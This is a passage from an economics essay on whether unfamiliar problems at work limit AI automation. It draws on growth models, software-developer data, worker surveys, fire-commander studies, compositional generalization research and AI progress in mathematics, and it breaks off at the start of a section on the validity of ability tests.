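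Their full simulations add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks stay human. In the slower scenario, keeping a few tasks human forever makes no visible difference for 75 years, because growth over that period is limited by how slowly machines take over the tasks they can eventually do.

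Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example of a weak link is intellectual work. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The main objection is that history may be a poor guide to AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. (Jones and Tonetti's numbers are still changing. Bayesian Investor cites 13 percent growth by 2040 for their fastest scenario.) Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two more specific criticisms. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, but companies would have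 strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding up output. The model also leaves out digital workers, which are AI systems that add to the supply of labor and can multiply much faster than people.

Both criticisms seem right, but digital workers relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the work that causes it. A million more copies of a model that can't answer the accountant's hard question would leave the accountant as busy as before. Targeted research might be enough to automate a task that needs practice and good data, but training on past problems may not help if the bottleneck is a stream of problems nobody has seen before.

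### Passing exceptions up

Firms already have a way to keep unusual problems from holding up routine ones. In a 2000 model by the economist Luis Garicano, workers at the bottom of a firm solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest to somebody more knowledgeable. This saves training, because only a few people need to learn the rare solutions. It also separates the exceptions from the routine work, which must happen before displaced workers can move.

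In a standard version of the model, the number of workers one expert can support is

workers per expert = 1 ÷ (*h* × share of problems passed up)

where *h* is the time the expert spends on a question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If workers meet one problem an hour, pass up 10 percent and take 12 minutes of the expert's time for each, one expert can support 50 workers. If machines replace the workers and pass up only 1 percent, the same expert can support 500 machines. Even if machines cost nothing, the firm can't grow further without more experts or fewer exceptions.

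The remaining exceptions may be harder than the average exception was before. If each takes two hours instead of 12 minutes, the expert can again support only 50 machines, though those machines still solve many more problems for each exception. This also depends on the machines flagging the problems they can't solve. If a machine applies the wrong tax rule without flagging the case, Kremer's model applies again, and one bad step spoils the product.

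In Garicano's model, workers pass exceptions to experts, who can solve them because they know more. The experts needn't reason better, so an AI system with broad enough training could do both jobs using crystallized skill. Fluid intelligence becomes necessary only for problems that nobody in the firm or in the training data has solved.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended this model to AI. Their main result, as Ide summarizes it in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), is that AI mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people if it can't work alone, and the most knowledgeable if it can. AI that can't work alone can still advise the least knowledgeable, answering questions they would otherwise pass to someone who knows more. Autonomous AI can do routine work for the most knowledgeable people, so they can apply their knowledge to more problems.

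In Ide's own model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Junior workers learn unwritten skills by working beside experts, and their routine labor is part of what they give in return. If machines take over that labor, the best experts may take on fewer juniors, leaving more of them to learn from less skilled experts. A firm that relies on people to handle exceptions could therefore end up with fewer people able to handle them. Ide also notes that if automation lets each top expert run a larger operation, more juniors may learn from the best. He thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the more pessimistic case better.

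### Code written and software released

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

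| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which work without supervision and submit their changes for review, brings the combined effect to 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. The commit and release figures aren't quite comparable, because autonomous agents can't publish releases, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero. Without these agents, commits rise by about 140 percent and releases by the same 30 percent, so most of the gap remains.

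The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23 percent. Busy periods could therefore account for only a small part of the measured effect of AI tools on commits.

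Demirer and colleagues then fitted a chain of production functions like the one above, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The best fit for autocomplete has an elasticity of 0.25, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of finished files by at most 59 percent and the number of releases by only about 9 percent. Interactive agents did better than that, presumably because they also help with later stages. But the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so it describes the case in which workers can't move. Demirer and colleagues present the fit as suggestive.

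The study can't show whether the gap comes from work that needs fluid intelligence, because it didn't measure how unfamiliar the developers' problems were. AI may be writing the routine code while people solve the unfamiliar problems that stand between code and a release, but several more mundane explanations also fit the data.

One possible explanation is human review. If a person has to approve each bug fix, a hundred ordinary fixes still need a hundred readings, even if none involves a new kind of problem. Demirer and colleagues favor human bottlenecks as the explanation, but their model assumes that AI output needs review, and they don't measure how long reviewing takes. Some of the extra code may also be padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people. That could partly explain why lines of code increase more than files, but it can't easily explain why commits increase so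 much more than releases.

Demand can also limit output. A developer whose users want an update once a month has little reason to publish three. App store data show that the supply of software can grow without more people using it. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings, stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't show whether the new apps are worse or there are too many for people to find and try.

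Solving unfamiliar problems could still matter in several of these stages, such as working out why a program fails on one customer's phone or what to change when users dislike the app. If such problems cause the gap, it should be much narrower for routine maintenance than for new products, and hiring more reviewers shouldn't close it. If review causes the gap, it should narrow as soon as companies trust AI to approve ordinary changes, even if the AI gets no better at solving unfamiliar problems.

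## How often workers meet unfamiliar problems

How far unfamiliar problems hold back automation depends partly on how often workers meet them. Large surveys ask workers about related problems, such as those that take a long time to solve or that nobody foresaw. The share who report them ranges from about one in eight to more than four in five, depending on the question.

### What workers report

The most specific question comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers people aged 16 to 65. In 2023 it asked workers in 31 countries and economies how often they usually face "complex problems that take at least 30 minutes to find a good solution", on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). According to the OECD's *Which skills are used where*, the average answer was less than once a week, and 13 percent of workers said they faced such problems every day.

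That figure averages positions on the scale, so it can understate how many problems workers meet. If one worker answers "every day" and another "never", their average is 3, which means less than once a week, even though together they meet at least five problems in a working week. The 13 percent who meet complex problems daily are enough on their own to bring the survey average to about 0.65 problems a week per worker. Counting everyone else's problems, the average could be close to one a week, even though the average answer is lower.

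Two other surveys used broader questions. In the *Sixth European Working Conditions Survey*, Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, asked workers in 2015 whether their jobs involved certain things at all. Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) asked 20,000 workers in 2006 whether certain demands came up often, sometimes or never, and reported the results in *Arbeit und Beruf im Wandel, Erwerb und Verwertung beruflicher Qualifikationen*.

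| Survey | What workers reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | Complex problems needing at least 30 minutes, every day | 13% |
| Eurofound, 2015 | Job involves solving unforeseen problems | 83% |
| Eurofound, 2015 | Job involves learning new things | 72% |
| Eurofound, 2015 | Job involves complex tasks | 63% |
| BIBB, 2006 | Often have to react to unforeseen problems and solve them | 52% |
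| BIBB, 2006 | Sometimes have to do so | 42% |
| BIBB, 2006 | Often have to recognize and close gaps in their own knowledge | 28% |

Almost half of European workers in 2015 had monotonous or repetitive tasks, and 83 percent solved unforeseen problems, so at least roughly three in ten must have done both in the same job. A cashier, for example, may scan groceries all day and still have to work out what to do when the till rejects a customer's voucher.

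These demands vary a lot by occupation and qualification. In Germany, 70 percent of graduates often had to solve unforeseen problems, compared with 35 percent of workers without a vocational qualification. Eurofound (2025) found that 92 percent of professionals learned new things at work in 2024, compared with 75 percent of craft workers and 40 percent of people in elementary occupations such as cleaning. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, the gap between occupations is 49 percentage points for complex tasks and 62 points for difficult decisions. The OECD also found that managers, professionals and technicians use cognitive skills more often than other workers. These findings complicate the expectation that AI will automate office work first, because many of the people who do office tasks report the most problem solving, even though those tasks may be the easiest to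 record and practise.

The OECD's *How has skills use changed over time* shows that, across 27 countries and economies, workers solved complex problems somewhat more often in the survey's later round than in its first, which ran between 2011 and 2017. The increases were large in Ireland, New Zealand and Estonia, while Italy and Poland had small declines. Most of the overall change happened within occupations, so it doesn't simply reflect workers moving into jobs like engineering. The share of Europeans who solved unforeseen problems rose only slightly, from 81 percent in 2005 to 83 percent in 2015.

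The share of Europeans with monotonous or repetitive tasks also changed little between 2005 and 2015, according to Eurofound. Decades of office computing evidently haven't eliminated problems or tedious work. Software may have taken over some routine steps and left people more time for the rest, but even if it did, we wouldn't know whether the remaining problems are new to anyone.

### Long, unforeseen and unfamiliar

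The surveys give such different figures partly because they count differently. Eurofound includes anyone whose job involves unforeseen problems at all, so a worker who meets one such problem a year might answer yes. BIBB lets workers decide what "often" means. The OECD names specific frequencies and leaves out any problem that takes less than half an hour to solve.

The questions also concern different properties of a problem. Some invented examples show how these come apart:

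| Problem | Takes 30 minutes to solve? | Unforeseen? | New kind of problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ward manager fits 40 nurses into next month's rota | Yes | No | No |
| A waiter's card reader fails during lunch | No | Yes | No |
| A mechanic spends all morning tracing a rattle to a loose bracket | Yes | Yes | No |
| A customs officer has ten minutes to classify a product that no existing category fits | No | Yes | Yes |

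Only the customs officer has a new kind of problem, but it takes ten minutes, and the OECD's question covers only problems that take at least half an hour. The 13 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many workers meet unfamiliar problems every day. Teaching may be a real example of work in which short, unfamiliar problems go uncounted. Teachers often have to deal with something unexpected in class, but they usually have only a minute or two to respond. In the OECD's figures for the education sector, problem solving ranks eleventh out of twelve skills by frequency of use.

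The OECD's results by type of employer also suggest that complex problems are often familiar. After adjustment for occupation, education and other differences, workers in firms with more than 1,000 staff score 0.27 points higher on the five-point scale than those in the smallest firms. The OECD suggests that big, hierarchical firms need more documentation, coordination and analysis. Such work can take hours even when it is routine, as when six departments have to agree on a delivery date every month. Part-time workers score 0.41 points lower than full-time workers, perhaps partly because they work fewer hours and so have fewer chances to meet a problem.

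Asking workers whether they lack skills comes closer to measuring how often they meet unfamiliar problems. In Eurofound's 2024 survey, 13 percent of workers in the European Union said they needed further training to cope well with their duties, but the figure ranged from 2 percent in Portugal to 29 percent in Austria. A fourteenfold difference in actual skill gaps seems implausible, so much of the variation probably comes from how workers understand the question or how willing they are to admit a gap.

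All these surveys also measure unfamiliarity relative to the respondent's own experience. Nearly everything is unfamiliar to a trainee, including problems that a colleague has solved many times. The OECD found that learning at work declines steadily with age, as we would expect if experienced workers gradually run out of new things to learn. The OECD itself suggests that older workers may get less training or be less motivated to learn. An AI system's training may also cover much of what is new to one worker.

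Surveys can also undercount unfamiliar problems. An experienced nurse may calm a frightened patient without noticing that there was a problem to solve, and so never report it. If nobody has recorded how nurses do this, the problem could be unfamiliar to a machine.

### Routine work and familiar work

Economists often divide work into routine and non-routine tasks, following a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people did not understand the rules well enough to write them as computer code. The non-routine share of work therefore doesn't measure how often workers meet unfamiliar problems.

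"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) classifies calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine tasks. Its non-routine tasks include medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people, but also cleaning and driving a truck. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, the paper finds that as computers spread, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on non-routine cognitive ones.

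Driving shows that a non-routine task need not be novel. A commuter may drive the same road every morning for twenty years, but the task was non-routine because no programmer could write down everything the driver did to judge a gap in traffic or guess that a cyclist was about to turn. Developers got around this by training systems on enormous amounts of driving, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. The taxis still meet some unfamiliar situations, but most of what made driving non-routine could be learned from examples.

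A task can also be both routine and new. When a government changes its tax tables, a payroll clerk has to do a calculation that nobody has done before. This is a new case in the sense used earlier, but the rules are explicit and ordinary software can apply them. The routine share of work therefore measures how much work conventional programming could automate, but it is a poor guide to how much would remain after training on broad experience.

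Jobs can also become more routine without disappearing. Fernández-Macías, Hurley and Bisello (2016), in *What do Europeans do at work?*, found that the most routine occupations in Europe were shrinking, while traditionally non-routine occupations had become considerably more routine. A bank could make its loan officers' work more routine by giving them a scoring formula and a checklist. This would probably help automation, since standardized decisions are easier to record and grade. But the officers would still need to notice when an applicant didn't fit the formula.

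### One unfamiliar step in a hundred

Even if unfamiliar problems are rare at any given moment, they can be common in whole projects. If each step has a chance *p* of being unfamiliar, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance that a project of *n* steps contains no unfamiliar step is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each step of a 100-step project independently has a 1 percent chance of being unfamiliar, the chance that every step is familiar is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A system that handles every familiar step perfectly and fails on every unfamiliar one would get 99 percent of steps right but finish only about 37 percent of its projects without help.

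| Unfamiliar steps | 10-step projects with none | 100-step projects with none | 1,000-step projects with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

The survey answers can be misleading in the same way. A worker who meets one unfamiliar half-hour problem a week spends just over 1 percent of a 40-hour week on it, but will typically meet about four during a month-long project.

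The 37 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar steps are independent, but in practice they probably cluster. A tax return for a business with an unprecedented kind of income may raise ten unfamiliar questions, while the next nine returns raise none. If the same 1 percent of steps were all concentrated in one project in ten, 90 percent of projects would contain no unfamiliar steps. A firm could then automate those projects from start to finish and give the rest to people, provided it could tell them apart early enough.

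The completion rate also depends on how often the system fails on unfamiliar steps. If it solved half of them, it would complete 61 percent of the 100-step projects in the independent case. Moderate fluid intelligence could therefore help a lot in long projects, even where unfamiliar steps are rare. A system might also get past some of these steps by asking for help, which would delay the project without making it fail.

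### How much a rare problem is worth

The OECD chose to describe tasks by frequency, rather than by complexity or how critical they are to the job, because workers can recall frequency more easily and judge it more objectively. But a rare problem can be worth far more than a common one. Suppose an accountant prepares 200 tax returns a year. For 198 of them, the work is familiar and worth $500 to each client. The other two raise unfamiliar questions, and the right answer saves each client $50,000. Those two returns are 1 percent of the total but account for about half of the value ($100,000 out of $199,000).

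Some unfamiliar problems are worth almost nothing to solve. Working out how to use the office's new coffee machine may take some reasoning, but the firm loses little if nobody manages it. The most valuable work in a job may be familiar, such as a surgeon's thousandth appendectomy.

Giving more weight to highly paid workers, to account for the value of their work, may not change the results much. In the German survey, 52 percent of all workers often had to solve unforeseen problems. If graduates earned twice as much as everybody else, weighting the answers by pay would raise that figure only to about 55 percent. Most of the uncertainty is about how value differs between tasks within a job, because the accountant's salary covers the 198 ordinary returns and the two unusual ones together. The value of solving a problem also depends on how much other work has to wait for the solution.

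### Measuring novelty directly

Researchers could measure how often workers meet unfamiliar problems by studying a sample of actual tasks. They might recruit 2,000 workers across many occupations, pick ten of each worker's recent tasks at random, and ask what the worker did and how long it took. For any problem that came up, the worker would say whether the solution came from memory, a manual, a colleague or fresh reasoning. The researchers would also record how much money was at stake and what other work was delayed.

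Specialists in each occupation would then classify the problems as new cases, new combinations or new kinds of problem. At least two specialists should judge each problem independently, since their disagreements would show how unclear the boundaries between these categories are. They would also search for an existing solution in documents from before the worker met the problem. This would distinguish problems new to the worker from those new to everyone, which none of the survey questions above can do.

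If 1 percent of the 20,000 tasks involved a new kind of problem, the study would find about 200 of them, enough to estimate the overall share but not to compare many occupations. If only 0.1 percent did, it would find about 20. Because a random sample would miss most of the rare but expensive problems, the researchers would also need to ask each worker about the most costly unfamiliar problem of the past year. They should also follow some projects from beginning to end to see whether unfamiliar steps cluster.

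An existing survey could supply the participants. *BIBB/BAuA-Erwerbstätigenbefragung 2024* (van Berk, Hall and Rohrbach-Schmidt, 2026) describes the latest round of the German survey, which covered 20,006 workers, recorded their occupations in detail and allowed for follow-up interviews on special topics. With employers' permission, researchers could also give the same tasks to an AI system trained only on material from before the tasks arose. If the system failed mainly on problems with no earlier solution, that would support the view that unfamiliar problems are the obstacle to automation. If it failed just as often on familiar problems, the obstacle would more likely be missing context, poor tools or gaps in its training.

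## Whether new problems at work are combinations of familiar parts

Many problems that seem new at work may be new combinations of familiar parts. When the bakery bought a van and moved to another state, its accountant already knew every rule that applied. If most new problems are like this, a machine that had learned the parts would rarely encounter anything wholly unknown. But it would still have to combine them, and learning the parts doesn't guarantee that it can.

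### Decisions at unusual fires

Fire commanders often face situations that no manual covers exactly, and they have little time to think. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that were challenging or out of the ordinary. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these, or 81 percent, the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response to it. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was very different from the rest:

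| How the commander decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar kind of situation | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared several options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Devised a response to an unfamiliar situation | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

An oil tank at a pumping station ruptured in midwinter, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like the fire that followed. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day only planning. The fire took a week to contain, and the chiefs succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. A problem that was new to the chiefs was, for the consultants, a new case of a familiar kind. A machine trained on records of the consultants' earlier fires might have suggested the same answer on the first day, without fluid intelligence.

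Other incidents show commanders combining familiar parts. In one, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign. The commander imagined using each of the two standard rescue harnesses and rejected both, because they attach from the front. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which a rescuer can buckle on from behind. He worked this out in less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped out of hers and was caught by a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that a rope, also a familiar part, would have worked better. He hadn't thought of it because crews no longer regarded ropes as rescue equipment.

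Familiarity can also help people notice that something is wrong. A firefighter in a burning house sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water did little, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. Klein and colleagues infer that he reacted to a mismatch between this fire and the patterns he knew. A machine that detected mismatches this way could pass unfamiliar problems to a person even if it couldn't solve them.

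The 81 percent figure is uncertain. Some of the incidents were more than five years old when the officers described them. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision, so the researchers had to infer many of the decision points and sometimes suggested the alternatives themselves. They didn't formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision in the same way. About 85 percent of the decisions took less than a minute, which leaves little time for anything except recognition, so the figure may not apply to work with looser deadlines. The study also didn't measure how often the officers were right. Klein and colleagues present their model as a hypothesis, though they point out that choosing difficult incidents should have made recognition look rarer than it normally is.

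### Invention as recombination

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models even invention, where new parts should be most common, as the crossing of old ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. There are *n*(*n*−1)/2 possible pairs among *n* ideas, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Each successful cross can then be crossed with other ideas, and the possibilities soon outnumber what researchers could investigate. *Recombinant Growth* concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by thinking of new ideas than by turning them into usable form.

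Jones's later model in *Recipes and Economic Growth* helps explain why such rapid growth in the number of combinations need not cause explosive economic growth. The model treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which very good results are rare, so combinatorial growth in the number of draws produces ordinary exponential growth in the economy. For example, 20 ingredients allow about a million recipes and 40 allow about a trillion, but if recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of the trillion is only about twice as good as the best of the million.

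Patents also provide direct evidence. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) analyzed American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners choose from about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each invention new. Of these patents, 77 percent had at least two codes. About 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination of codes, and 40 percent reused an existing one. These proportions stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries, even though examiners added new codes much more slowly after about 1870. By this measure, modern invention relies almost entirely on existing technologies.

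However, examiners choose the codes after the invention exists, when its parts are much easier to see. They also reclassify old patents whenever they add a code. The patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class, so it counts as a fairly narrow combination. The study doesn't measure how good or important the inventions were. Its results support the view that new inventions have familiar parts, but they don't show how much reasoning it took to find the right ones.

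### Forty-one billion combinations

Suppose a job draws on 1,000 familiar parts, such as rules, tools and techniques, and each new problem needs four of them. The number of possible sets is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ÷ 24 ≈ 41 billion

No training set could include every combination. If a practice task costs $4,400 with computing power, as assumed earlier, one task for each combination would cost about $180 trillion, or three years of the world's wages by Mechanize's estimate. Most combinations would never come up because nobody needs them, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, an example from Youn and colleagues. But developers can't tell in advance exactly which ones will.

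A machine that has learned the parts must therefore work out how they behave together. The accountant has to see that splitting the van's costs by state affects the split by purpose, and the fire commander had to foresee that a belt made for a bulky coat would be loose on a slender woman. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a crucial step for models was to recognize that a task combined several skills and match each skill to the right stage.

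The machine also has to find a useful set. Checking all 41 billion would take a person about 1,300 years at one set per second. A computer checking a million per second would finish in under 12 hours, provided it had a reliable test for recognizing a good set. Programmers can often supply such a test, but a fire commander can't try a million rescue methods on one person. Human inventors don't search at random. Youn and colleagues calculate that random search would almost never produce the same combination twice, yet the reuse rate is 40 percent.

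### How researchers test machines on new combinations

In machine learning, *compositional generalization* is the ability to solve unseen problems by combining familiar parts. Researchers usually test it by training a model on separate skills, or on some combinations of them, and then giving it combinations they left out of training.

*OMEGA* (2025) tests this in mathematics at three levels, which roughly correspond to a new case, a new combination and a new kind of problem. At the easiest level, a model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and then must count them inside a twelve-sided figure. At the middle level, it learns to find the greatest common divisor of polynomials and, separately, to solve for roots, then gets a problem that needs both. At the hardest level, the usual method doesn't work and the model needs a different strategy. Models often scored above 69 percent on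 isolated skills, but they did much worse when they had to combine them and almost never found a new strategy.

Since then, researchers have asked whether training can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra exercises in which each answer fed into the next. If a model's early training included some chains of two exercises, reinforcement learning improved its performance on chains of three to five. If the model had practised only the separate skills, reinforcement learning on the same chains produced no improvement. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

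Two other experiments suggest that practice helps. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-step problems carried over to three-step ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models handled unseen combinations better when they were trained on whether their final answers were correct than when they were trained to imitate correct answers. Models trained by imitation tended to overfit the most frequent combinations in the training data. Combining may therefore be partly a learned skill, in which case enough varied practice could give a machine some of what would otherwise look like fluid intelligence.

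*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) still described language models as unreliable at combining familiar problems. It presented a system that reduces how much of this the model has to do. The system stores a long document outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model with a simple question, and assembles the answers. Each copy gets only a short task of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new.

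After training on short tasks, this system generalized to tasks between 2 and 64 times as long, while the same model on its own improved less. Some of what it learned also transferred between subjects. For example, training it to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of tasks that can be divided up in the same way. Someone who meets an unfamiliar problem at work usually has to find the right way to divide it first. The models they trained are also much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the limits of current AI.

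### Chollet's claim and the mathematics of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Chollet said in Fast Company Middle East's interview *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that AI models had more knowledge than people but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time", meaning when they face a new problem. He described fluid intelligence as combining known patterns on the fly to form a new model of a problem. On this view, crystallized skill may not be enough to solve a new problem at work, even if all its parts are familiar.

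Over the next nine months, AI models solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May, OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Many mathematicians considered the disproof AI's most significant result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

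By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomials can reverse the effect of other polynomials. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

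djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One might suspect that AI does well mainly by trying many candidates until it finds a counterexample. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

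There is good evidence that some of this work recombined known ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick, and two papers that developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Some other open problems may also be solvable with known techniques. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, had wondered whether techniques unknown to Erdős could solve many of the more obscure ones.

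But Sauer also called the solutions deeply creative, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. The number of tokens used also suggests that the model did more than try combinations one after another. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. At just 1,000 tokens per candidate, 20 million tokens would cover 20,000 candidates, a negligible fraction of the 41 billion sets in the example above. The model must have had some way of telling which ideas were promising, which could be fluid intelligence or a mathematician's learned sense of what tends to work.

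Chollet's claim that models recombine knowledge poorly no longer seems right for mathematics, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during the year counts against it more generally. The evidence fits his broader position better. In January, Chollet and colleagues expected AI to produce new scientific knowledge in fields where training covers the subject well and feedback is verifiable, and mathematics meets both conditions well. They also wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. The models' success on hard problems doesn't refute that claim about efficiency, because they have learned from far more mathematics than any person could read.

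Whether these results count as recombination depends on what we treat as a part. Every formal proof combines axioms and rules of inference, so if those are the parts, all of mathematics is recombination. If the parts are published techniques, Sauer's two examples look like recombination, but a proof that introduces a new technique does not. The bakery's bitcoin was ambiguous in the same way, since we could see it as a new kind of problem or as another use of the barter rules. We therefore learn little about how much fluid intelligence a solution took by calling it recombination, unless we also know how hard the combination was to find.

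Researchers could test this by training a model only on work published before some date and then giving it a problem that people later solved with a new technique. If the model reinvented the technique, familiarity with the solution couldn't explain its success. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes the one comparable test with AI training methods, in which the models did badly. More complete records would help in assessing the October results, since OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372.

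Mathematics also suits machines unusually well for reasons that have little to do with novelty. An open problem normally comes with a precise statement, most of the relevant techniques are in print, and a failed proof does no harm. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and publish the 9 percent on which it made progress, while a firm needs an answer to the particular problem that is holding up its work. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Similarly, the bakery's accountant can look up all the tax rules but still has to discover that there is a problem, because only the owner knows that the van sometimes carried floor tiles.

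## What human mental ability tests say about the need for reasoning at work

If work takes a lot of reasoning, people who reason well should be better at it. Psychologists have checked this since the early twentieth century by comparing workers' scores on mental ability tests with how well they do their jobs. Most of these tests measure general mental ability. People with higher scores tend to perform better, particularly in complex jobs, but psychologists disagree about how much better. Much of the advantage seems to come from what high scorers have learned, and a machine might learn the same things in another way.

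### How psychologists estimate validity

A test's validity coefficient is the correlation between people's scores and some measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. It is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores explain, so a coefficient of 0.5 means the scores explain 25 percent.

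Raw correlations tend to be too low, partly because ratings are unreliable. Supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise hides some of the connection between ability and performance. To correct for it, researchers calculate

*r* = raw correlation ÷ √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers.

Range restriction also lowers the raw correlation. If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, its employees all have similar scores, and the firm never sees how the other applicants would have done. The correction uses *U*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees:

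validity = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

In the most influential studies, the psychologist John Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60. He estimated that scores varied 0.67 times as much among the employees in a typical study as in the whole workforce, which makes *U* about 1.49. With these values, a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32 after the first correction and 0.45 after the second. The variance explained rises from 6 percent to 10 and then 21 percent, so the final estimate depends heavily on whether the second correction is right.

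### The classic estimates

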